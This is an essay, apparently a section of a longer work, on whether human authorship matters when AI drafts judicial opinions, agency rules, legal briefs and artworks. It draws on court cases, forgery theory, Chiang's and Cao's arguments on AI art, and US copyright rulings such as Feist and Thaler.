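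Courts have already ruled on judgments that judges did not write entirely themselves. In *Cojocaru* (2013), a case about a baby's injuries at birth, the trial judge had copied 321 of his 368 paragraphs from the winning side's submissions. The Supreme Court of Canada disapproved, but held that copying alone doesn't invalidate a judgment. The challenger has to show that a reasonable person would conclude that the judge hadn't put his mind to the issues. The trial judge had rejected some of the winning side's arguments, which suggested that he had thought about the issues himself. Colombia's Constitutional Court reasoned similarly in 2024 about a judge who had quoted ChatGPT in a ruling on an autistic child's medical costs. It found no breach of due process, because the judge had consulted the chatbot only after deciding the case.

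The Canadian test is whether the judge thought about the case, and writing the opinion is only one way of doing that. Pym would fail if anyone found out, but a hypothetical Judge Ortiz who studied the file, decided the case, told a model her reasons and corrected its draft would pass.

### When anyone can write a good opinion

Richard Re's *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions* (2024) considers judges like Ortiz, assuming that AI tools become very good. Re separates the rule a court adopts, the result it reaches and the opinion that justifies them. A judge can work on each of these alone, take guidance from AI or delegate the work to it. Colin Birss, an English appeal judge, used AI cautiously when he asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law he already knew. He put the paragraph in his judgment and called it "jolly useful".

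Re thinks that AI could make judges more thoughtful if they asked it for the strongest opposing arguments before deciding. It could also find points that a poor lawyer had missed. But many judges will want to save time. A judge who decides quickly and then has AI write the justification will seldom discover that the decision can't be justified, because the model can write a justification for nearly anything and won't object as a stubborn clerk might. Writing opinions can also shape a judge's character. An irritable judge who makes herself write courteously, case after case, may become more courteous, and she would lose that chance if software made her opinions courteous for her.

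Re's larger worry is that AI could make legal reasoning irrelevant by making it abundant. Good legal argument has always been expensive, which discourages people from fighting the law where it is clear. If AI can write a polished opinion for either side of any dispute, the public may stop reading opinions and judge rulings by who voted for them and who benefits. To prevent this, judges might give up AI drafting and make human authorship part of their professional ethic, and the public might admire a great judge as it admires a chess grandmaster. Re also sees that judges have a stake in claiming a wisdom that machines lack, and that the claim could itself become empty rhetoric.

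As another remedy, Re suggests having a neutrally tested AI tool write a dissent in every case and circulating it before the court rules. This seems the more promising idea, and more useful to litigants than a brilliant judicial writer, since it would make judges face the best objection whether or not they write their own opinions.

### Asking a model what the law means

In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. In a later case about the phrase "physically restrained", he asked each of three models his question ten times and was reassured that the answers mostly agreed.

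Grimmelmann and colleagues find two gaps in this method. The first is reliability, since small changes to the question, the model or its settings often changed the answer. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) similarly found that models' readings of legal texts shifted with the wording of the question and matched people's judgments only weakly to moderately. The second gap is whether the answers measure the right thing. A large, careful survey of people eating breakfast cereal would give a stable figure for the temperature of the sun, but it would be a bad way to find out the temperature. Thirty similar answers show that the models are consistent, but they are evidence of what ordinary people mean by a phrase only if there is independent reason to think that the models' answers reflect ordinary usage.

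Better models may close both gaps, but Grimmelmann and colleagues also make an argument that doesn't depend on error. A jury's verdict is a word or two, and a coin toss could produce one with far less effort. People would be appalled by such a verdict, because a verdict gets its authority from the jury's deliberation. Disciplinary authorities agree. In 2003, Michigan's Supreme Court sanctioned a judge who had tossed a coin to decide which parent would have the children at Christmas. Grimmelmann and colleagues make the same point against the lawyer Adam Unikowsky, who gave Claude the briefs from a US Supreme Court term. Claude agreed with the court in all but ten cases, and in those he often found Claude more persuasive. Unikowsky suggested that AI judges could reproduce the diversity of human judges with a random ideological factor. Grimmelmann and colleagues answer that judges with different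 philosophies are useful because they approach a case differently, whatever result they reach.

The comparison to a coin is slightly unfair, because a model, unlike a coin, processes the whole case file. Grimmelmann and colleagues also say that what counts as adjudication depends on social practice, and practices change, so their argument supports a conclusion about present courts better than it supports a permanent ban. They accept AI for producing counterarguments and for routine tasks where people can test it against known answers, such as spotting a common invalid clause in leases. On their argument, a judge must make a rational effort in good faith, but the work need not be hard, and in an easy case it may take ten minutes.

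### The "hard look" at regulations

American agencies that write safety or pollution rules must also give reasons for them, and courts strike down rules that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". Most judges can't tell whether a limit on lead in factory air is the right one, so they examine the agency's explanation rather than the rule itself. They ask whether the agency considered the relevant evidence and connected it to its choice. Lawyers call this "hard look" review. In 1981 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld standards for coal-fired power stations in a 110-page opinion, with about 45 pages on the agency's evidence and arguments.

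The usual justification for hard look review is that agencies decide better when they have to explain themselves. Critics reply that a judge who can't assess the rule can't assess the explanation either. Stephenson (2006), in *A Costly Signaling Theory of Hard Look Review*, offers a justification that avoids this objection. Suppose a thorough explanation costs an agency $2 million in staff time. An agency that expected little from a rule wouldn't spend that much defending it. Judges can therefore infer from a detailed record that the agency thinks the rule is worth having, even if they can't follow the technical reasoning. The inference helps them only if agencies and courts tend to value the same things, which Stephenson assumes they do on average.

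If AI can produce the same record for $200, the record no longer works as a signal, much as a tailored letter stops showing that a student is keen. A court that wanted only the signal could look for something else the agency gave up for the rule, and Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour suggest political capital. But giving up political capital doesn't make anyone think through the rule, so a court that wanted deliberation would have to protect human drafting or find something else that makes officials think. A contributor to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that officials who have already settled on a rule may change their minds while writing its defence, and that a first draft by AI could prevent this.

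In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to draft rules. The department's general counsel wanted a draft in 20 minutes and said, "We want good enough." Someone presenting the tool to staff described most of the explanatory text in such documents as "word salad". This is a crude form of the output-oriented account, because it values neither the process of writing nor much of the document.

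Bridget Dooling, a professor of administrative law, takes nearly the opposite view. In *Ghostwriting the Government* (2025), she argues that writing and thinking are so closely connected that an official with a duty to reason can breach it by letting someone else write the reasons. In a post on Notice & Comment, she applies this to contractors and interest groups as well as machines. She doesn't think having a person check the draft is enough.

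Jordan Ascher's *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) is more permissive. Ascher says agencies should treat a model like a junior employee whose work needs real review, and should not use it where checking the work takes as much effort as doing it. A lawyer can check a model's claim that a rule is consistent with one case, but checking that it is consistent with every relevant precedent would mean doing the research again.

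Ascher also argues, with Lewis on Notice & Comment, that Congress expected agencies to actually reason, so rubber-stamping AI output would be unlawful. That duty may be hard to enforce, though. In a dispute over livestock fees, the Supreme Court said in 1936 that "the one who decides must hear", but in 1941 it told lower courts not to probe the secretary of agriculture's mental processes. Another Notice & Comment post therefore predicts that if a rule's stated reasons hold up, courts will rarely ask how the agency used AI. Those reasons may not show how the decision was made either, because a model's explanation of its choice may not be the real one, as The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (2026) points out.

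### The case for cheaper law

Supreme Court justices have formally had law clerks for about a century (Dane 2020, *Law Clerks*), and clerks now write most American judicial opinions. If letting someone else write is a breach of duty, many respected judges have been in breach for decades. Dooling's argument seems to imply that at least some of them have, and to her credit, she doesn't invent a special rule for machines. But most lawyers will probably conclude that a judge can adopt someone else's words. This precedent helps Ortiz more than Pym, since nobody defends a judge who signs a clerk's draft without knowing what the case is about.

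Litigants mostly want a correct decision, quickly and at a price they can afford. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans get too little or no legal help with 92% of their serious civil legal problems. The tenant with the wheelchair would benefit greatly from a free tool that found the cases on wear and tear and told her which photographs to bring. It would be unreasonable to ask her to do without it so that lawyers can keep practising their craft.

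Nevada has planned to have AI draft rulings on unemployment benefit appeals for a human referee to approve. A claimant with rent due may care most about getting a ruling quickly. But AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) warns that such drafts suit overworked officials who want something to rubber-stamp. Re raises a subtler problem. Many appeals now end in a one-line denial, which AI could expand into a clear, kind explanation. The losing party might find that more satisfying. But if the model wrote the explanation afterwards without knowing why the judges ruled as they did, it would be misleading, because the reasons wouldn't be the court's.

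### Whether people accept it, and what courts allow

If the authority of courts depends partly on what people accept, experiments matter more here than in mathematics. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia asked Americans to rate the fairness of imagined legal proceedings, some before a human judge and some before an AI. People rated the human proceedings as fairer. The gap shrank when the AI held a hearing or gave decisions that were easier to interpret, and an AI that held a hearing could seem about as fair as a human who didn't. The gap seemed to come mainly from beliefs that the human would be more accurate and thorough, and less from doubts about whether the judge understood the litigant's perspective.

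*Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms* (2023), by Gizem Yalcin and colleagues, found that people expected algorithmic judges to be faster and cheaper but trusted human judges more, especially in emotionally complicated cases. The participants were online, had nothing at stake, and were responding to machines much weaker than today's. The study did not test what courts now face, a human judge signing an AI draft. If people prefer human judges largely because they expect them to be more accurate, some of that preference should fade as AI improves and people notice. The preference would then be weaker evidence that judging is essentially human.

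Courts' own rules on AI are mostly about responsibility. New Jersey's 2024 principles allow judges and their staff to use AI only for selected purposes, such as gathering and organising information at an early stage. Guidance for judges in England and Wales, first issued in 2023, makes them personally responsible for what is issued in their names, but doesn't generally require them to disclose how they prepared a judgment. Canada's Federal Court promised in 2023 not to use AI in making its judgments without first consulting the public. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, systems that help judges interpret facts and law count as high-risk, and the preamble states that the final decision must remain with people.

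Two American cases show why the courts worry. In July 2025, federal judges in New Jersey and Mississippi withdrew rulings after lawyers found serious errors in them, including invented quotations. The judges later explained that an intern in one office and a clerk in the other had used AI, and that the drafts had gone out before the usual review. Also in July, the federal courts' administrative office issued interim guidance cautioning judges against delegating core work, such as deciding cases, to AI. Ortiz could probably work as she does under most of these rules, though New Jersey's look stricter.

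### How juniors would learn

Harlow can write a good opinion in two days because he spent years as a junior lawyer, finding cases and writing first drafts that a senior lawyer harshly criticized. If models do that work, firms will save money now, but it is unclear how the next Harlow will learn. In *Writing Is Not Thinking*, the economic historian Johan Fourie argues that writing produces both a manuscript and the judgment its author will have next year, and that AI can improve the manuscript while weakening the judgment. Fourie is discussing scholars, and thinks the damage depends on what they delegate. He considers it risky to have AI put a problem into words for the first time, but thinks easier drafting lets an author test more versions of an argument.

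The same is probably true of junior lawyers. American courts have let lawyers use predictive software to sort documents since 2012, and few people miss doing this by hand. Junior lawyers learn much more by working out a client's problem from a muddled file.

There is little direct evidence about lawyers. In a 2025 trial led by Daniel Schwarcz, 127 law students did six legal tasks with or without AI, and AI made them considerably faster on most of the tasks. The trial measured the work they produced but not what they could do afterwards, which was the important measure in the Turkish mathematics experiment. The AI-assisted programmers' weakness at finding errors is a reason for concern, since finding errors is most of what a supervising lawyer does, but that result may not apply to law.

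Evidence about jobs is broader but also indirect. Gleb Tsipursky's *AI Should Deepen Human Judgment Instead of Erasing Apprenticeship* (The Humanist, 2026) reports Stanford's analysis of American payroll records up to June 2026. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of similar workers in less exposed occupations. The gap was 15% a year earlier, and there was no comparable gap for experienced workers. The figures cover many occupations and don't show that law firms have stopped training people. New American law graduates were still finding work at record rates in 2025.

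Tsipursky would have juniors check AI's work against the evidence, handle the exceptions and hear senior colleagues explain their decisions. That might work, and would be better than much of the training juniors get now. But it takes senior people's time, which no client wants to pay for, and a firm that trains juniors well may lose them to one that doesn't. Firms could therefore each act sensibly and still leave the courts short of experienced judges in twenty years.

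### How much depends on the lawyer's effort

Almost every objection so far has been about what a judge or official owes to other people. The tenant can complain that Pym never looked at her photographs and that his opinion claimed he had, but she couldn't complain if Harlow had found the case easy and written the opinion in an hour. A month of agonising by Harlow wouldn't have helped her if the landlord had bribed him. The parties are owed attention, honest reasons and someone who answers for the decision. Effort has only instrumental value to them, as a sign of these things or a means to them. The case for training juniors is instrumental too, because the public needs good judges for as long as people do the judging.

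The remaining reason to value lawyers' own writing is its benefit to them. *Against Generative AI In Legal Writing* (2025), a litigator's post on Letters Blogatory, imagines a colleague asking what difference AI drafting makes if the judge can't tell. The litigator responds by asking whether the colleague has done everything possible to develop a voice as a writer. The post argues that people have "mushy" ideas that mature only through writing and repeated revision, and that writing is integral to personal growth and satisfaction. On Bradford's theory, a difficult brief written well is also an achievement.

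A lawyer's own development is a good reason for her to write, and a translator has the same kind of reason to translate. But a lawyer works for a client, often at an hourly rate. If a model could produce an equally good brief in an afternoon, and she spent two weeks on it for her own development, she would have to explain the high bill to the client or not charge for the extra time.

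## Expression: human making in the arts

People who buy paintings usually care a great deal who painted them, whereas a client who gets a good brief rarely minds who wrote it. When a painting turns out to be a fake, its price collapses, although the canvas has not changed. Either the buyers wanted something that nobody can see by looking, or they were confused about what they wanted. Much the same can be said of someone who admires a picture and then thinks less of it after learning that a machine made it.

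The Dutch painter Han van Meegeren believed that critics had failed to recognise his genius. As Denis Dutton tells it in *Artistic Crimes* (1979), he planned to forge a Vermeer, wait for the critics to praise it and then announce that he had painted it. He ground his own lapis lazuli and used badger-hair brushes to avoid leaving a modern bristle in the paint. In 1937 a leading authority on Dutch painting called his *Christ and the Disciples at Emmaus* "every inch a Vermeer". Forgery proved too profitable to give up, and he made more than a dozen fake old masters, one of which reached Hermann Göring's collection. After the war the Dutch authorities prosecuted van Meegeren for selling a national treasure to the enemy, and he argued in his defence that he had painted it himself.

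Van Meegeren's fake Vermeers look poor today. The philosopher Nelson Goodman suggested that experts had judged each new Vermeer against the accepted ones, so once a van Meegeren was among those, his mannerisms counted as Vermeer's. Historians who grouped the fakes separately could easily see how alike they were. Goodman concluded that even if two pictures look identical now, knowing that one is a forgery is a reason to look harder, because someone may learn to see a difference. This applies to AI pictures too, but looking harder only helps if there is a difference to find. Philosophers therefore usually imagine a perfect forgery, one that no eye or instrument could tell from the original.

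### Only what can be seen or heard

In his 1965 essay *What Is Wrong with a Forgery?*, Alfred Lessing argues that nothing is aesthetically wrong with one. People enjoy a picture's colours, its composition and the way it treats its subject, and a perfect forgery has all of these. The writer Arthur Koestler thought that anyone who preferred a worse original to a better forgery was either confused or a snob. Lessing did think that van Meegeren's pictures lacked something, because Vermeer had found a new way of painting in the seventeenth century and nobody could find it again in 1937. But he treated this as a fact about the history of art, separate from whether a picture is beautiful.

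Suppose a songwriter spends a month on a three-minute song about emptying her late father's flat. A man who has never heard of her then types one sentence into a music generator and, by chance, gets an identical recording. On Lessing's view, listeners have no aesthetic reason to prefer either one. This view is less philistine than it sounds, because it explains how people can love a folk tune without knowing who made it, and it protects unknown artists from buyers who look at the signature first.

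Lessing's view works better for melodies than for words. If a songwriter includes a line about the keys her father kept, the line refers to a real man and his keys, while the same line in an AI-generated version refers to nobody. A defender of Lessing can say that the song should move a listener who thinks the father is invented, just as novels move their readers. That seems right, but a listener who learns that the father was real may still learn something about the song.

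### The work as a performance

Dutton replies to Lessing and Koestler with an example of another recording. A listener is enthralled by a pianist's speed and control in Liszt's *Transcendental Études*, but loses his enthusiasm when a friend mentions that the pianist played at practice tempo and the engineers sped up the tape. Dutton thinks this response is legitimate, because the listener believed he was hearing a person play those notes at that speed with ten fingers, and part of what he admired was that someone could do it.

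Dutton holds that every work of art involves a performance in this sense, including paintings, where viewers never see the artist at work. A work represents how somebody solved problems and made do with the available materials. Painters in fifteenth-century Italy, for instance, had to give the Virgin Mary a red robe and a blue cloak, which are hard colours to harmonise. Ghirlandaio shrank the cloak and toned it down with grey, and Filippino Lippi covered the robe with it completely. Viewers who don't know the rule can enjoy the colours, but they miss how the painters dealt with it.

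On this view, a forgery is wrong because it misrepresents an achievement. A wrong attribution is neither necessary nor sufficient for that. A musician who announces an improvisation and plays something he prepared at home has misled his audience, though every note is his own. Conversely, some respectable stanzas by Keats would need little reappraisal if they turned out to be Shelley's.

Dutton's argument clearly counts against the generated song only if the man passes it off as his own singing, which would misrepresent the achievement just as the speeded-up tape does. If he labels it honestly, he misrepresents nothing. Dutton wouldn't object to electronically speeded-up piano music either, once listeners knew about it. They would admire the engineers' handling of tempo, which is a different kind of achievement from the pianist's but not necessarily an inferior one.

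It is hard to say what the achievement in the generated song is, and whose it is. The man typed a sentence. The developers did something very hard, but they did it once, for all the songs the generator will ever produce, and hardly anything in this one reflects a decision they made about fathers or flats. Dutton borrows a thought experiment from John Dewey in which someone admires an object as a primitive artifact, then discovers that it is a natural accident. The admirer can still call it jagged or graceful, but not witty or economical. A generated song is somewhere between the artifact and the accident, because the model learned what moves people from a vast number of human songs. The song's wit may belong collectively to the people who wrote those songs, in which case it would be real wit, but not the wit of any particular person. Dutton, writing in 1979, had no reason to consider an achievement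 shared among so many people.

In a note to the essay, Dutton quotes Kendall Walton, another philosopher of art, who remarks that someone who believes in an all-powerful God may see God's hand in the Grand Canyon but won't think of it as an achievement, since making it was too easy. The same reasoning suggests that AI pictures will become less impressive as achievements even as they get better to look at. The example also shows how much Dutton's view depends on admiration, since a person can love the Grand Canyon without admiring anyone for it and not miss out on much.

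Dutton insists that reference to origins belongs to the very concept of art, so caring about them isn't just a custom or a taste. This claim is the weakest part of the essay. Even if the concept of art includes origins, someone could enjoy songs under another concept and ask what they had lost. Hyde offers a more modest way to state the disagreement, using "aesthetic value" for the value that comes from a work's aesthetic properties and "artistic value" for the rest of what makes a work good. Lessing can then be right that a perfect forgery has all of the original's aesthetic value, and Dutton can also be right that it lacks some of the original's artistic value.

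### The making as the work

Gregory Currie went further in *An Ontology of Art* (1989), arguing that a work is a type of action, that of discovering a certain structure (of notes, words or colours) by a certain path. The path includes what the artist already knew and the problems they were trying to solve. Two composers who arrive at the same notes have therefore made different works if their paths differed, but the same work if their paths were the same, even if they lived on distant planets.

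On Currie's theory, the songwriter and the man with the generator have not made the same song, because they took different paths. Hers went through the flat and the verses she threw away, while his, if it makes sense to call it his, went through a prompt and an enormous amount of arithmetic. Under Currie's definition, though, it doesn't matter who takes the path. Currie had human artists in mind, but a machine that really did take the songwriter's path would apparently have made her song.

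David Davies argues in *Art as Performance* (2004) that an artwork is the artist's particular act of making it, not a type that others could repeat. The painting in a gallery or the recording of a song is the focus through which an audience appreciates what the artist did. On this view, if a songwriter spends a month on a song, then strictly speaking the song is that month of work, and the recording is what it left for people to hear. If a man gets a song by prompting an AI, his work is a few seconds of typing. Songs that a program put online without anyone asking for them would not be works at all, though people could listen to them. This is about as strong as a constitutive claim can get, since the work cannot be decoupled from the process of making it.

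Davies's theory, which identifies an artwork with what the artist did, conflicts with ordinary speech. People say that Picasso's *Guernica* hangs in Madrid, but on this theory the work was completed in 1937 and can't hang anywhere. Davies accepts such conflicts because he thinks a theory of art has to fit the way thoughtful critics discuss and value it, and those critics pay close attention to what artists did. His theory therefore depends on critical practice and can't be used to prove the practice right. If critics spent the next fifty years reviewing AI pictures without caring where they came from, the same method might lead to a different theory.

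A different work isn't always a better one, however. Currie's and Davies's views allow the songwriter's version to be worth more, but anyone defending her version still needs a reason like Dutton's, that what people do in making art is itself worth appreciating.

### Chiang's many choices

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made the most widely discussed argument against AI art in his 2024 New Yorker essay, *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*. He argues that "art is something that results from making a lot of choices" (quoted in Boucher, *Yes, AI makes "Art"*). Chiang estimates that a ten-thousand-word story involves about ten thousand choices and a hundred-word prompt about a hundred. He says the model has to fill in the rest by averaging what other writers have done or by imitating one of them.

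In an interview with Andrew Erickson, *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention* (2025), Chiang imagines a kiosk with a vast library behind it. A customer types in a plot idea, and a librarian finds the closest existing book, changes the proper nouns and hands over the text. Even if every book in the library is out of copyright, the customer isn't the author of the result, just as having an idea for a flying car doesn't make someone its inventor. Chiang doesn't object to tools that prompt a writer to write. Philip K. Dick threw coins and consulted the *I Ching*, an ancient Chinese book of divination, to decide what should happen in *The Man in the High Castle*, but he still had to write the novel, and the coins didn't make him any faster.

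Boucher, who thinks AI can make art, calls the definition vague, and it is, since filling in a complicated tax return also takes a lot of choices. The number of choices can't matter much either, or a bad trilogy would be better art than a haiku. The argument is better read as a claim about proportion, that somebody has decided most of what is in a work of art.

Even in that form, the argument has trouble with some things people accept as art, such as photographs. A camera records every leaf on a tree without the photographer deciding on any of them. In 1884 the US Supreme Court rejected the argument that photographs have no author, made by a company that had copied Napoleon Sarony's portrait of Oscar Wilde. The Court ruled for Sarony because he had posed Wilde and arranged the costume, draperies and light. Chiang similarly thinks that a camera allows many choices, though people took a while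 to discover them. He doubts that the same will happen with text prompts, because a good control has to be predictable and offer as many degrees of freedom as the thing it controls. A pilot's yoke controls more kinds of movement than a steering wheel, and Photoshop gives a painter far more control than a sentence does.

This criticism is fair when someone types a sentence and accepts the result. It is much weaker as a prediction about the technology, because developers keep adding ways to change one part of an image or one line of a verse without changing the rest. In *Why Ted Chiang was wrong* (2024), Oliver agreed with Chiang that AI was writing bad poetry but disagreed that the nature of the technology explained it, and thought the cause was still unknown.

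Found objects are a harder case for Chiang. In 1917 Marcel Duchamp bought a urinal, signed it "R. Mutt" and submitted it to an exhibition as *Fountain*. He decided nothing about its shape. Sol LeWitt's wall drawings often consist of a short written instruction that other people carry out. One from 1970 reads "Vertical lines, not straight, not touching, covering the wall evenly," which is a very small input for a very large output. The drafters make the missing choices, as Chiang could point out, but the world credits the drawing to LeWitt.

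In *Appropriation and Authorship in Contemporary Art*, Irvin (2005) explains why some artists who copy other people's work almost exactly still count as authors, while forgers don't. Irvin argues that artists bear ultimate responsibility for whatever aims they pursue, whereas the activity of forgery sets the forger's main aims. On this account, someone who exhibits a picture they prompted an AI to make could be an author if they use it to say something, as Duchamp was. A model that produces a landscape for a customer looks more like the forger, since the customer's request sets the aim.

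Most people who generate pictures, however, want something like a nice landscape, and their nearest precedent is the patron rather than Duchamp. In 1503 Isabella d'Este, the marchioness of Mantua, commissioned a painting from Perugino under a contract that specified the figures and the scene in detail and forbade him to add anything of his own. Nobody calls her the painter. If she had sent the same instructions to an image generator, she presumably still wouldn't have been the painter, and the picture would have had no human painter.

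People who prompt and edit at length are a different case. The film director Bennett Miller, whom Chiang discusses in the essay, generated more than a hundred thousand images and revised them repeatedly to arrive at twenty for an exhibition. Chiang doesn't dismiss this. He objects that companies sell their products to people who want to avoid such work, as most customers do. This objection doesn't apply to Miller.

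### Whose reasons shaped it

Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human?*, holds that a work belongs to a person to the extent that the person's judgments and reasons shaped how it developed. This test of authorship doesn't depend on the number of prompts, the share of the work that a machine did, who had the first idea or who picked the final version. Someone could generate a hundred thousand images with very little judgment, for example, by pressing a button until one pleased him.

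The starting point is "meaningful human control", an idea from the ethics of automated systems. A system is under such control if it responds to the relevant human reasons (tracking), and if there is an identifiable person who understands the system and their own role in it (tracing). Cao argues that tracking needs changing for art, because artists often don't know their reasons beforehand and find out what they want by seeing what they don't want. The revised version has four conditions:

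1. The person's reasons can form and change during the work, in response to what turns up.
2. The person takes up those changes or rejects them, instead of merely drifting towards whatever the system offers.
3. The changes make a difference to what happens next, so that they aren't explanations invented afterwards.
4. The person can refuse the system's default and start off in a direction that it never proposed.

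Someone who asks an AI system for a cat in boots may get one, but the style, pose and mood come from the system's defaults. Picking the best of four cats changes little. Cao's third condition is the most useful in practice, since anyone can look at an attractive picture and say that it was what they had in mind. Cao's questions for artists include what they would reject even if it looked impressive, and whether a stranger with a similar prompt would have got almost the same work. The man with the generator fails both tests, but Miller could well pass.

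The objection that artists often can't explain themselves does little damage to Cao's account. A painter who can say only that something is wrong, and who keeps changing the picture until it isn't, is acting on a reason. The patron is a harder case, because Isabella d'Este had firm reasons and the power to reject, so she seems to count as a part-author under Cao's conditions. Cao allows for shared authorship, and perhaps she deserves a share. But editors and film producers can meet the same conditions, and Cao concedes that meeting them isn't enough to make someone an author.

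Cao's most important distinction is between outsourcing execution and outsourcing judgment, and only the outsourcing of judgment worries Cao. People who can't draw may have noticed something about their neighbours that no trained painter has, and an AI tool that does the drawing may let them show it. In that case AI has added to human expression.

How far artists can separate judgment from execution depends on the art. A director can leave the lighting rig to others and still decide how a scene should look. Answering questions for Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities in *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (2025), Chiang points out that a writer's medium is sentences, and says he doesn't know what a technology that gave writers more control over them would be like. Most of a writer's judgment goes into choosing the words. The philosopher R. G. Collingwood thought the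 two were inseparable in all art, because he believed artists don't know exactly what they feel until they have expressed it. If so, they can't delegate the expression and keep the judgment. Working back and forth with a model might still help them find out what they feel, but only if they reject most of what it produces.

### "Not art" and "worth less"

Critics of AI pictures often say that they aren't art, and defenders argue that they are. Philosophers of forgery distinguish the claim that a work isn't art from a weaker one. Sherri Irvin notes in *Forgery and Aesthetic Understanding* that some hold that a forgery isn't an artwork at all, while others, including Dutton, hold only that the judgments people made while they thought it genuine are invalid.

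Whether AI works are art and whether they lack value are separate questions. A sunset isn't art but may be more beautiful than most paintings, while a dull watercolour is art and may be worth very little. If galleries and critics decide to call generated pictures art, they will be art in the ordinary sense of the word, but a songwriter's month of work will matter as much as it did before. The claim that AI works lack the value of something a person did is therefore easier to defend than the claim that they aren't art, and only the first bears on whether human making matters. AI works could lack that value and still be beautiful, useful and occasionally better than anything else available.

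Irvin argues that a forgery does harm beyond the picture itself. People learn how to look at paintings partly by trusting experts about which ones are good, and Irvin thinks this trust is appropriate and necessary, despite Koestler's charge of snobbery. A fake in a museum therefore corrupts the standard by which viewers learn to see genuine paintings, as van Meegeren's fake early Vermeers did. Unlabelled AI pictures in the style of a living painter could do similar harm to that painter's reputation.

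### The listener's interest and the artist's

Listeners and artists have different reasons to care whether a person made a work. Many listeners want contact with another mind. Leo Tolstoy defined art in these terms, as one person passing on to others a feeling he had lived through. Someone who has just buried her own father and hears the song about the flat may take comfort in knowing that another person has been through the same thing. If an AI generated the song, it doesn't come from any one person's loss, although many people like her wrote the songs the AI learned from.

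This interest doesn't require the song to be autobiographical. A songwriter whose father is alive can write it, and a singer can mean words that somebody else wrote, much as people mean the verses in the sympathy cards they sign. The song doesn't have to take much work either. One written in ten minutes may put a listener in closer touch with its writer than one that took a year.

Chiang imagines a machine that produces a new and moving image each time someone presses a button. He thinks no one could react with rapture to every one, because knowing that the button is always there would make the images seem disposable, whereas a museum is moving partly because visitors know how exceptional its contents are. He concludes that the value of art doesn't lie only in the object. The conclusion may be right, but the example doesn't separate human origin from scarcity. Nobody is enraptured by every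 painting in a large museum either. If a painter finished a fine canvas every hour, people might tire of those too. Yet people don't tire of sunsets just because there will be another tomorrow. A better test would hold the number of pictures fixed and vary only what viewers believe about who made them, as psychologists have done.

Artists have an interest in having a voice and in mastering a craft, and AI can serve one of these while damaging the other. In 2024 the country singer Randy Travis, who had lost most of his speech to a stroke, released a song for which an AI tool had converted another singer's performance into his voice. He and his producer wanted a particular sound and worked until they had it. The tool restored his voice, and it would have been unreasonable to expect him to sing the song himself. Cao's untrained observer also gains a voice when she can finally show people what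 she has seen. But she doesn't learn to draw, so the tool hasn't helped her if that was what she wanted.

Expression also needs an audience, and the songwriter, like the translator, could lose hers to a machine. How much of it she would lose depends on how many listeners want contact with a person as well as a good song about a father.

### What American copyright protects

American copyright law does not protect purely AI-generated works, but the reasons for this rule have little to do with human labour.

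Rural Telephone, a company in northwest Kansas, published a directory of its customers, as state rules required. Feist, which published directories covering wider areas, copied entries from it without permission. Some lower courts had held that the "sweat of the brow" that goes into collecting facts could earn copyright, but in *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co.* (1991) the Supreme Court unanimously rejected this. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote, in a passage the Los Angeles Times (1991) quoted, that protection depends on originality in selecting and arranging facts, not on industriousness. An alphabetical list of names has no originality, so Feist could freely copy the entries Rural had collected.

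The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register the copyright in a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, naming an AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its only author and himself as its owner. The Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 the D.C. Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, agreed that the author must in the first instance be a human being. The judges relied on the wording of the Copyright Act, which ties the length of protection to the author's lifetime and refers to the author's heirs and signature. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal, according to Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. The ruling therefore stands, but the justices did not necessarily endorse it.

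Most people who use AI are somewhere between Rural and Thaler. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains how the Office treats them. Authors can use AI as an aid without losing protection, and whatever they wrote or drew remains protected if it is perceptible in the output. Creative selection, arrangement and editing can also qualify. The Office held that, with the technology generally available at the time, prompts alone didn't give a person enough control over the result. Revising the prompts many times doesn't help, because copyright protects "original authorship, not hard work", as the Office says in a passage that Linklaters quotes. In a 2023 decision about the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, the Office had already protected the author's text and the arrangement of the pages but not the individual images, which she had generated with AI.

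Jason Allen is challenging this approach in a federal court in Colorado. Allen used the image generator Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won the digital art competition at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. Allen argues that more than 600 prompts easily amount to original authorship and that Midjourney is a tool like Sarony's camera, Mondaq reports. In January 2026, the Office asked the court to rule against Allen. The court had not decided by July, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026).

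Allen might do better under Cao's test than under the Office's. If the 600 prompts followed a changing idea of what the picture should be, Allen's reasons guided the picture. But copyright protects only the expression of an idea, and the Office treats prompts as ideas that the machine expresses. Cao bases authorship mainly on judgment, while the Office looks for control over the details of the finished picture, which is closer to Chiang's view.

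*Feist* and *Thaler* show that American copyright rewards neither effort nor results. Rural's effort did not entitle it to protection, and Thaler's picture would have been ineligible even if it had been a masterpiece. The law requires a small amount of originality from a person. A songwriter gets the same protection for a song that took a month as for one that came to her in the shower. *Feist* therefore does not support Locke's view that labour creates ownership, which Goetze's argument about theft relies on.

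The law also gives little support to the idea that human making is valuable for its own sake. The US Constitution lets Congress grant copyright to promote progress, and a machine doesn't need that incentive. Other countries have chosen differently, apparently without thinking less of artists. Britain's 1988 copyright act protected computer-generated works with no human author and treated whoever made the necessary arrangements as the author.

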